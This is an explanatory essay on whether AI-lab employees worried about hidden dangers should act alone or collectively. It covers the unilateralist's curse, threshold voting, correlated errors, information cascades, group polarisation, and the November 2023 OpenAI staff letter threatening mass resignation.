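# Collective employee action at AI labs as an alternative to acting alone

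## Why well-meant solo action happens too often, and the rule proposed against it

Employees of AI companies sometimes think their employer is doing something dangerous or hiding a danger it has found. Such an employee can act alone by leaking documents, sabotaging a project or denouncing the company in public. Collective action means seeking colleagues' agreement and then acting with them, through an open letter, a joint threat to resign, a union drive, or a pledge that binds only once enough others have made it. Staff at several leading AI companies have tried at least one of these collective methods since November 2023.

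Much of the case for going to colleagues first rests on an argument about error. Suppose a researcher at an AI lab has read and copied test results that, as far as she can tell, management is keeping from regulators. She could send them to a reporter on her own, and nobody at the company could stop her. She wants neither money nor fame, and she may well be right about the danger. But nineteen colleagues have read the same results, and so far none of them has sent anything out.

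Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a reason why she should take those nineteen people into account even if she never speaks to them. They claim that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the step happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. They call this the unilateralist's curse. They define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the others do. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), circulated as a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

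The clearest historical example Bostrom and colleagues give is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have carried out in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and the descendants of such rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. A case closer to the researcher's involves a secret. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* printed the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which its staff had pieced together. Probably only four governments had the secret then, and each had chosen to keep it. The staff thought that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite, and that ending it justified the risk of helping countries that were seeking the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the staff were wrong.

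### The model

Suppose N people can each take some step, such as publishing the test results. The step has a true value V*, which is positive if it would do good on balance, negative if it would do harm, and the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows V*. Each person's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent, so one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

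Write F for the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Now suppose V* is negative, and everyone ought to hold back. A person does hold back as long as her error stays at or below −V*, the amount it would take to lift a bad step up to zero. That has probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N people hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is whatever remains:

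P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If a step has V* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the harm is about the size of an ordinary misjudgment. F(1) is 0.841, so one person deciding alone would go ahead 16 percent of the time. With five people, the chance that nobody goes ahead is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.42, and somebody goes ahead 58 percent of the time. With twenty, the researcher and her nineteen colleagues, this rises to 97 percent, even though nobody in the group is more careless than the person deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes one half at four people, but their formula gives 49.9 percent for four, so it takes five.

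The same formula, worked for other values, gives the chance that somebody takes a harmful step:

| True value V* | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% |

In every row, the probability that someone takes the step approaches certainty as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues prove in the working paper that this fails only when errors have a maximum size and the step is too bad for even the largest error to disguise. With twenty people, a step worth −3 almost never happens, because it looks terrible to nearly everyone. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives an expected loss for twenty people of 0.97 at −1, 0.74 at −2 and only 0.08 at −3. So, at least with normally distributed errors, most of the expected harm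 comes from moderately bad steps that a sensible person could sincerely mistake for good ones. Leaking an ambiguous safety evaluation could easily be such a step.

When everyone is free to act, good steps are rarely missed. If V* is +1, a group of five fails to act only when all five wrongly judge the step harmful, which happens about once in ten thousand tries. A lone decision-maker would miss the same opportunity 16 percent of the time. But the same freedom also means that harmful steps get taken.

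This lopsidedness produces the curse even though everyone in the model cares only about the common good and makes estimates that are right on average. The highest estimate decides the outcome, although Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that the group's average opinion should be very good. The highest of five estimates lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of twenty about 1.9. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is usually the one who overestimated the prize most and so pays too much.

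Selfishness and bias can also distort an employee's judgment. Someone who would enjoy being famous for a leak has a further reason to misjudge in favour of leaking, while someone who would lose a fortune in shares by speaking up has a further reason to err towards silence. Bostrom and colleagues note that if people are biased towards caution, the curse may usefully offset that bias up to a point. But with enough people, someone will still make a large enough mistake to act when they shouldn't.

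### Where the curse does damage

An AI lab differs from the model in two ways. The value of a public accusation depends on who makes it, since a senior researcher is more likely to be believed than a contractor. Colleagues who read the same reports and eat lunch together also share errors, which changes how much their agreement is worth, as the next section explains. The basic mechanism still applies, because it requires only some independent variation in judgment and more than one person able to act.

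How much the unilateralist's curse matters in practice depends on what happens after someone acts. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that existing institutions often keep the problem in check. His example is a chemist whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug but warns that it may have side effects. Many competitors are running similar screens, so the curse gives the chemist reason to worry about being too optimistic. The chemist should still almost certainly pass the molecule on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious mainly where there is no such later stage, as with small chances of extreme harm, areas that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies. He says future AI fits all three descriptions.

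The researcher's options differ in how far they put her in the chemist's position. If she files an internal complaint or takes the results to a regulator in confidence, other people will examine them before any drastic step is taken, and a mistaken estimate will waste some time and lose some goodwill. If she puts the files online, nobody can review them first. Going to a reporter adds a check, since editors review stories, but that check can fail. Bostrom and colleagues use the press as an example of the curse: if several outlets hold the same sensitive information, it takes only one editor in favour to make it public. A determined leaker can try one newsroom after another, so the decision again falls to the most optimistic person, in this case an editor.

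Reversibility matters for the same reason. An employee can withdraw a complaint but not documents that thousands of people have downloaded. The unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible steps, but it still applies, because people waste effort undoing one another's work and may not notice the harm in time.

### The spoiler case

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can stop something, because the more people who have that power, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge and block something good. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays dead. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains many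 vetoes, but some may come from an honest estimate that the resolution would do harm. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying that it would hinder peace talks.

In a spoiler case, the most pessimistic judge decides, so good initiatives fail too often. If V* is +1 and each of twenty people holds a veto, the chance that at least one of them wrongly uses it is again 97 percent. Armstrong's *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012) describes a unanimity rule as the original problem in reverse.

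Employees of an AI lab can be spoilers, who block a joint effort, as easily as they can be initiators, who start something alone. One person with access can wreck a training run. Quiet negotiations between worried staff and management may fail if anyone talks to the press. If a group agrees to publish a letter only when every member signs, each member has a veto, so the group publishes fewer rash letters but blocks too many worthwhile ones. Threshold rules, discussed next, address how many people should have to agree.

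### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of "unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" by the amount that, *ex ante* (before anyone knows how things will turn out), "would be expected to lift the curse". A policy lifts the curse if it would be expected, when followed by everyone in such situations, to remove the surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause.

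The principle specifies how much a person should lower the probability of acting alone, but not how to do so. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways, which amount to talking with others, discounting one's own judgment and deferring to others.

People who could each take the step can talk to each other and pool their data and reasoning, in the hope of resolving their disagreement. The researcher might learn from a colleague that the alarming results came from a broken test, or that management told the regulator a month ago. Or she might persuade the others. But talking takes time, and the people concerned may not know who the others are. Sometimes the disagreement is about disclosure itself. If the hidden danger is a method for misusing a model, explaining it to many colleagues already spreads it. People can also share everything they know and still disagree.

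**Discounting.** A careful bidder in an auction bids less than she thinks the prize is worth, because if she wins, she was probably the one who overestimated it. The researcher can do something similar without consulting anyone. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so she should judge the step's value as if all the others had considered it and decided against it. In that case, she is the most optimistic person in the group.

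Under simple assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much this should raise her cut-off for acting. The true value and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and everyone knows how many people there are and uses the same cut-off. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. If four people each act on any positive estimate, at least one of them will take a step worth −1 half the time. A cut-off of 1 reduces this to about 9 percent, but it also reduces how often at least one of them takes a step worth +1, from almost always to about 94 percent of the time.

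Armstrong proves that if identical people who cannot communicate all follow the best strategy for them to share, none of them can expect in advance to do better by being the only one to switch.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, takes the point further and says that the curse afflicts only people who act naively on their own impressions. The post simplifies the model. A step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of n people privately receives a signal that is right with probability p. Suppose everyone simply follows her signal. Then someone with a favourable signal, who assumes that all the others have stayed silent because theirs were unfavourable, should put the probability that the step is good at

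1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With five people and signals that are right 75 percent of the time, this comes to under 4 percent, so she should stay silent too. But everyone else can reason the same way. If they all stay silent whatever their signal, their silence gives her no information, and she has only her own judgment to rely on. The solution, borrowed from game theorists' work on jury voting, is to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. For fifteen people with 75 percent accuracy, if wrongly acting and wrongly staying silent are equally bad, each person with a favourable signal should act about 15 percent of the time.

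With those numbers in the post's model, a harmful step happens 99 percent of the time if all fifteen follow their signals. If they discount their signals by randomising as described, that falls to about 43 percent, which is still high, and they miss a good step about 18 percent of the time. The post concludes that a majority vote would do far better.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could reason like this, since people at best roughly approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real decision is seldom a single number. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more hopeful, citing an experiment in which individual jurors responded to this kind of strategic consideration and a study of federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. The auction evidence doesn't transfer well to employees, because firms bid repeatedly and can learn from their losses. An employee with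 a secret will probably face the choice only once, without knowing how many colleagues have seen the files or how often people like her misjudge such things.

Even if the exact numbers are wrong, the adjustment should go in the same direction. A barely favourable estimate shouldn't be enough, and the more people who could have acted and chose not to, the stronger her case ought to be. But their silence counts only if they weighed the question. If nineteen colleagues skimmed the report or were afraid of losing their jobs, their silence is very weak evidence about whether publication would do good.

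**Deferring** means that people keep their own opinions but let a group or an institution decide what they do. Bostrom and colleagues offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In principle, almost any arrangement that replaces many separate decisions with one will work. They show this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to take the step may decide whether to take it. In the example with V* = −1, this rule lowers the danger for a group of five from 58 percent to 16 percent, the same as for a single person. Nobody would accept such a rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment.

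Bostrom and colleagues suggest more usable norms, such as deferring to existing laws or customs, provided that the curse would lift if everyone did so. A group of scientific journals set up such a custom in the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to seek outside advice on them. For a lab employee, the equivalent might be a legal reporting procedure or the company's own channel for safety complaints. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that such a procedure may itself be biased. This is quite possible when an employee complains that management is hiding something and management runs the channel.

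Where no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines that most of the field accepted. The scientists worked by consensus, but Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among those able to take the step, with everyone deferring to the result. In their five-person simulations, voting does nearly as well as knowing the step's true value. If a vote is impossible, a person can imagine one and act only if she thinks the majority would be in favour. An imagined vote is less reliable than a real one because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains anyone who realises she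 is more optimistic than most of the group.

### What the principle requires of the employee

The researcher could follow the principle without telling anyone, because it does not always require an actual vote or a consensus. Imagining a vote can be enough, and so can privately applying a stricter standard of evidence. If her evidence met that standard, she could send the files tonight and still have followed the principle.

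Bostrom and colleagues claim only a *prima facie* case for the principle, which other considerations can override, because some groups already have too little independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues from history that this has usually been true of humanity.

Consulting colleagues is one practical way for an employee to follow the principle, because it combines talking with deferring and spares her from estimating error distributions. But it works only if their answer can change what she does. If she has already decided to publish and asks colleagues only for their support, she will release the files whether she collects ten signatures or none, and consulting them has not changed how likely she is to act.

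## What requiring colleagues' agreement does to the risk of error

Suppose instead that the researcher and the nineteen colleagues who have also read the test results agree to send the files to a reporter only if enough of the twenty approve. This is a threshold rule, under which an action goes ahead only if at least k of N people approve it. N counts everyone eligible, including those who decline. The k-th most optimistic person therefore decides. That is the most optimistic person when k is one, as in the unilateralist's curse, and the most pessimistic when k is twenty, as in the spoiler case.

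Write p for the probability that one person approves. If the twenty judge independently, the number of approvals follows the binomial distribution, and

P(at least k of N approve) = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over j = k, k + 1, …, N

C(N, j) is the number of ways of choosing j people out of N. Each term is the probability that exactly j people approve, and the sum covers every outcome that passes the threshold.

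In the earlier model, the probability p that one person judges a step to be good is 0.159 for a harmful step worth −1 and 0.841 for a good step worth +1. The results below are for twenty people. Like the other calculations in this section, they illustrate how the rule works under simple assumptions, and nobody has measured these numbers at a real company.

| Approvals required, out of 20 | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V* = +1) goes ahead |
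|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.04% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 92% |
| 18 | under 0.001% | 36% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 3% |

Finding two colleagues who agree with her reduces the risk of error much less than the researcher might expect. With three approvals required, the harmful step still goes ahead 64 percent of the time, so most of the unilateralist's curse remains. The group needs to require five or six approvals just to get back to the 16 percent risk of one person deciding alone. Requiring ten almost eliminates the error and very rarely blocks a good step. Beyond about fifteen, the risk of blocking a good step climbs steeply, and it reaches 97 percent under a unanimity rule.

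Requiring about half the group to agree works well because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, a majority vote in effect follows the group's median estimate. A colleague who is wildly wrong therefore counts for no more than one who is slightly wrong. The rule is less effective when a step is only mildly harmful, because more people misjudge it. At V* = −0.5, at least ten of the twenty approve about 6 percent of the time, though the mistake then does less damage.

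### Fixed numbers in a large company

Thirteen approvals are reassuring in a group of twenty because they make up most of it, but they can mean very little in a large company. If a step is so plainly bad that only one person in a hundred would mistake it for a good one, a group of twenty would almost never produce thirteen approvals. In a company with 1,500 staff, about fifteen people would make the mistake on average, and the chance of finding at least thirteen willing signers is about 73 percent.

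For the less obviously harmful step worth −1, about 238 of the 1,500 would approve, so even a letter with 200 names could easily be a mistake. An organiser who keeps asking until thirteen people say yes will need to ask only about 82 on average, and about 69 of them will refuse. If she publishes only the thirteen names, readers won't know about the refusals, and she may have stopped thinking about them herself.

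The share of people who approve is more informative than the number. In the model, thirteen approvals out of twenty suggest that a step is worth about +0.4, while thirteen out of 1,500 suggest about −2.4, provided that everyone counted has considered the question. A required share also doesn't get easier to reach as the company grows, but it has to be high enough. Requiring approval from a tenth of the staff would stop the step that one person in a hundred misjudges but not the step that 16 in a hundred misjudge. Requiring approval from half would stop both.

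Even the share of colleagues who agree can mislead if the organiser chooses whom to ask. If 238 colleagues are mistaken, she could ask only twenty of them and get unanimous agreement. The organiser should decide who is eligible before she knows how people will answer.

Refusals also affect how much confidence a vote deserves. Suppose each person has the same probability c of judging correctly, whether the step is good or bad, and that both were equally likely beforehand. Then, according to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), the probability that the majority is right is

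1 / (1 + ((1 − c) / c)^d)

where d is the margin, the number of votes for the winning side minus the number against. The paper gives an example with fourteen voters who are each right 70 percent of the time. Before the vote, their majority has a 93.8 percent chance of being right. If they then split eight to six, this drops to 84.5 percent. By the same formula, two voters who agree with each other deserve exactly as much confidence as a hundred who split 51 to 49.

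A group can also use the formula to decide how large a majority to require. If leaking wrongly would do ten times as much damage as staying silent wrongly, the group should leak only when the odds that leaking is right are at least ten to one. If each of the twenty colleagues is right 84 percent of the time, a vote of eleven to nine gives odds of about 28 to one. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, the group needs a vote of at least thirteen to seven. These narrow margins are enough only if the colleagues make their mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption about people who work together.

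### When colleagues make the same mistake

The twenty have all read the same test results. If a broken test produced the alarming numbers, it misleads all of them. They may also have similar training, the same financial stake in the company and many of the same friends. Mistakes that people share for such reasons are called correlated errors.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that, under certain conditions, the probability that a majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these conditions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they judge independently, and they choose between exactly two options. *Bridging Dependence* warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode the advantage of a larger group or even reverse it.

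Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of her own, each accounting for half of the variance. Someone deciding alone is exactly as reliable as before. In a very large group the personal parts cancel out, but the shared part remains however many people vote. A majority will therefore wrongly approve the step worth −1 whenever the shared part is above +1. The shared part has a standard deviation of about 0.71, the square root of one half, so this happens about 8 percent of the time.

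| Who has to approve the harmful step (V* = −1) | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| One person deciding alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of 20 | 97% | 65% |
| Ten of 20 | 0.04% | 10% |
| A majority of a very large group | close to 0% | 8% |

Shared error makes the curse milder, since twenty people who think alike are less likely to include an extreme outlier. But it weakens the protection from requiring agreement far more. When ten of the twenty must agree, shared error raises the risk from 0.04 percent to about 10 percent, not much better than the 16 percent for one person. Averaging the twenty estimates would be about as accurate as averaging those of two people who judged independently, and adding more colleagues of the same kind would hardly help.

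Other work on dependent votes reaches similar conclusions. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) traces the mathematics to a 1992 article by Krishna Ladha, who calculated how competent voters with a given level of dependence must be for the majority to outperform the average voter. In that setting, strong positive correlation can keep the majority from approaching certainty of being right, however large the group. Kaniovski (2008) proves that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate up to a certain size, after which more members help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* explains that groups with the same correlation between every pair of voters can differ greatly in accuracy, so the exact harm from correlation is hard to predict.

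This affects whom the researcher should ask. Ladha showed that a majority can become more accurate when errors in one group tend to offset errors in another, even if some voters know little. Ten more people from the evaluation team would mostly repeat the team's mistakes. Someone in security or policy may know less about the test but is less likely to be wrong in the same way, and an engineer who can rerun the test might remove the shared error.

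*Bridging Dependence* warns that a bias everyone shares can make a vote favor the wrong answer. Suppose that fear for their jobs or the value of their shares makes all twenty colleagues underrate disclosure by 1.5, so that a good step worth +1 looks to them on average like −0.5. Each has only a 31 percent chance of approving it. If they act separately, at least one of them will almost certainly take the step. If ten must agree, it goes ahead only about 6 percent of the time, because the rule that protects against individual errors also stops a correct minority from acting.

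### Signing one after another

Even colleagues who begin with independent judgments may not rely on them when deciding whether to sign a letter, because letters usually circulate and each person can see who has already signed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that when people can see earlier choices, a group can lose most of the information its members hold, even if they all reason perfectly well.

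In Bikhchandani and colleagues' basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, which here means signing. Each has a private clue that is right with probability c, and sees what earlier people did but not why. The first person follows her clue. The second does the same as the first if his clue agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the evidence is then balanced. If both sign, a third person with an unfavourable clue should sign as well, because the two signatures outweigh her clue. She would sign whatever her clue, so her signature gives the fourth person no new information. He is therefore in the same position and signs too, as does everyone after him. The paper calls this an informational cascade, and it means that a letter with a hundred names may reflect only the judgment of the first two signers.

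Two early refusals can start a cascade of refusals in the same way. In a long line of people, the probability that everyone ends up following the wrong course is

(1 − c)(2 − c) / (2(1 − c + c²))

If each person is right 84 percent of the time, as in the example with V* = −1, the group goes wrong about 11 percent of the time. The cascade has begun after two people 87 percent of the time. If each person is right only 60 percent of the time, the group goes wrong about 37 percent of the time, only slightly less often than one person deciding alone, who is wrong 40 percent of the time.

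The model exaggerates in some ways. If the first signer designed the test, following her may be sensible. But people in the model see every refusal, whereas readers of a real letter may not notice how many people turned it down. This could make real signers too confident, although a careful reader would allow for refusals they can't see.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea with two urns. The experimenters secretly chose one urn and gave each participant a private draw from it. Participants then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. When the first announcements agreed, it was rational for later participants to follow them regardless of their own draws, and cascades formed in most such rounds.

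Earlier signatures can have much less influence outside the laboratory. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, posted 400 petitions about economic inequality on the website Change.org. They started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it, then counted how many other people signed. When people who signed several of the petitions were excluded, petitions that began with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and petitions that began with 59 gained 0.81. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, since it took about 150 starting signatures to attract one extra signer.

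Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) also found that the effect depends on the number of participants reported. In *Social Information and Political Participation on the Internet*, they randomly varied what people learned about how many others had taken part. This information influenced people most when the number was above a million.

Neither petition experiment closely resembles a letter inside an AI lab. Strangers on a website have little reason to think earlier signers know more than they do about tax policy, while a lab employee may have good reason to trust a colleague who has seen the test results. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger among friends and acquaintances. At work, early signatures may also reduce the fear of retaliation, which can help a good letter but makes the signatures harder to treat as separate judgments.

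An organiser can guard against cascades by asking everyone for an answer before showing anyone the list. She can also ask people to write down their reasons. In the 1992 model, if later people can see earlier people's clues as well as their actions, contrary evidence keeps accumulating and can eventually reverse a mistaken cascade. Cascades are unreliable and fragile because they rest on so little information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of theory and lists inaccurate decisions and fragility among its main findings. Many signers could withdraw if management published one convincing rerun of the test.

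### Talking among the like-minded

Collecting answers privately doesn't help if colleagues have already persuaded one another. Discussion can correct factual mistakes, but it can also produce group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further that way afterwards. Sunstein (2000) brought this finding into debates about how juries, courts and legislatures deliberate.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied how discussion among like-minded people changes their views. The 63 participants came from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and met in groups with others from their own city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the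 conservatives were more conservative.

*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even the opinions people gave anonymously were more extreme and more alike after discussion, so the participants were not just pretending to agree in front of the group. If the researcher spends a month in meetings with worried colleagues and then holds an anonymous vote, the anonymity protects the voters from management but does not make their errors independent again.

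A shift towards a stronger opinion can be justified, since colleagues who pool real evidence of danger ought to become more worried. The Colorado groups discussed political questions with no agreed answer, so the results can't show whether discussion took anyone further from the truth. They do show that agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who haven't yet discussed the question.

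How a discussion is organised seems to matter a good deal. Sunstein notes that the discussion groups run by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarise, which he attributes to the organisers presenting material on each issue with competing claims of fact and value. A lab employee could reasonably do something similar by writing out management's best explanation of the test results, inviting someone who finds it convincing, and recording everyone's view before and after the meeting.

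### Agreeing on a decision, or choosing an act that needs many people

The threshold rule changes what the twenty colleagues have agreed to do, but each of them still has the files and is just as able to act alone. This is a serious weakness when the act is disclosure, because one person can carry it out completely.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project affecting the whole world. Four agree to vote and accept the result. The fifth also wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it, because it would influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and because excluding it might encourage nations to comply. But the excluded nation could still launch the project.

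The same is true at the lab. If nineteen of the twenty colleagues follow a rule of ten and one does not, the chance that someone takes the harmful step worth −1 rises from 0.04 percent back to 16 percent, assuming independent errors. If five people ignore the rule, the chance is at least 58 percent, however the other fifteen vote.

Consulting colleagues can even increase the risk of a wrongful leak. Suppose only five people had seen the files, and the researcher shows them to fifteen more so that they can vote, which means twenty people can now leak. If none of them feels bound by the vote, and they have learned nothing from one another, the chance of a wrongful leak rises from 58 percent to 97 percent. She could describe the problem without sharing the files, but then her colleagues would have less to judge it by. So it makes sense to ask people whether they will accept the result of the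 vote before telling them much.

The alternative is to replace disclosure with an act, such as a strike or a joint resignation, that has its intended effect only if many people take part. A company can usually carry on if one engineer stops work in protest, but it may not be able to if several hundred do. One overoptimistic person therefore cannot bring about the result by ignoring a vote. This is a stronger safeguard than a promise, at least against the most optimistic person acting alone.

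Requiring colleagues' agreement does not guarantee a sensible threshold for action. The number of strikers needed depends on how easily the company can replace them, and nobody sets that number to balance the risk of taking harmful steps against the risk of missing good ones. If a training run depends on three specialists, those three may be able to stop it by staying at home, even in a company of 1,500. If the company can replace hundreds of people quickly, a strike may fail even if most of the staff support it for good reasons. Correlated errors, cascades and polarisation can affect strikers as they affect voters.

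A strike can pressure management to give the test results to a regulator, but it doesn't tell the regulator what they contain. If the danger is immediate and only publication would reveal it, a strike may be no substitute for publishing. But strikers can go back to work if they turn out to be wrong, whereas nobody can take back published files.

If an open letter reveals the hidden results, the disclosure is complete as soon as one person publishes it, and further signatures mainly add credibility. If the letter only demands that management release the results, its force depends much more on how many people sign and who they are.

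Collective action also requires many people to take a personal risk, and someone may approve of a strike but be too afraid to join it. Suppose a strike would be a good step, worth +1, and needs ten of the twenty colleagues. If everyone who approved took part, it would almost always go ahead. If each person who approves independently has a 50 percent chance of staying at work out of fear, the chance of reaching ten falls to about 31 percent. Some of those who stayed might have joined if they had known that nine others would, and a pledge that binds only once enough people have signed can give them that assurance.

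## The November 2023 threat by OpenAI staff to resign together

On Monday 20 November 2023, nearly all the employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, signed a letter threatening to leave together unless the company's directors resigned. They wanted their dismissed chief executive back and were not objecting to a dangerous project, but researchers worried about one could use the same method.

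A nonprofit board, which investors did not control, governed OpenAI's business. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. It also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman quit. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, ran the company for the weekend. On Sunday night the board refused to take Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Fortune (2023) reported that just before midnight the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead an AI lab there.

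### The demands and the count

The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, according to the copy quoted in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. They also wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated. Mobile World Live reported that the new directors they proposed were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had previously served on OpenAI's board.

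The signers complained that the directors were not competent to oversee the company. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) that they also alleged that OpenAI's remaining executives had urged the board to make way for a "qualified board", and that the directors had resisted and said the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission.

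The Information (2023) reported the threat at 6:49 a.m. Pacific time. The letter mentions Microsoft's offer, so staff must have finished the text and begun signing it overnight, within about seven hours. Reporters and employees then posted rising totals all day. The first count appears in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* and in Data Center Dynamics. Later counts appear in The Decoder, in Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* and in a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Several of these counts have no exact time, so the table lists them by size.

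| Time on 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 505 | 66% | Engadget, Data Center Dynamics |
| Hour not given | about 650 | 84% | The Decoder |
| Afternoon | over 700 | over 90% | Engadget |
| Hour not given | 721 | 94% | Data Center Dynamics |
| Hour not given | 730 | 95% | The Decoder |
| Hour not given | 737 | 96% | Maginative |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

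The final figure came from people with direct knowledge. The Associated Press had an earlier copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee. A slightly different final count, 745, also circulated. By either count, all but about two dozen people had signed.

The signers won most of what they demanded within two days. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the letter after helping to remove Altman. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on. Taylor became chairman of the new board, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation.

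### Why the board had to take the threat seriously

People who resign usually give up a lot, so a threat to resign is easy to doubt. Microsoft removed most of what OpenAI staff stood to lose. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees, and The Irish Times confirms that it had committed to hiring anyone who wanted to join. Other companies were also trying to hire them. The head of Salesforce offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and he extended the offer to staff whose US visas might be at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

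The number of signers made the threat harder to resist. A board can dismiss three rebels to discourage the rest, but a company can't survive the dismissal of 97 percent of its staff. The directors couldn't expect the remaining two dozen people to keep the products running while the board recruited. Replacing several hundred specialists would have been slow at any time, and now rivals were trying to hire the same people. Even the top job was hard to fill, and two well-known technology executives had reportedly turned it down before Shear accepted. Meanwhile, OpenAI's customers were approaching two competing developers, Anthropic and Cohere, in case the company fell apart.

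Some signers later said they had not meant their threat to resign. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, drawing on the same report, adds that most staff did not want to work for Microsoft, partly because they would have lost valuable perks. These are the recollections of a handful of anonymous people, and nobody knows how many staff would have resigned.

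The threat carried weight even if the board doubted some of the signers. If only a third had followed through, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, probably including many of those competitors most wanted. Late on Monday the directors were still prepared to test whether staff would really quit, according to The Irish Times, but they gave way before the threat was tested.

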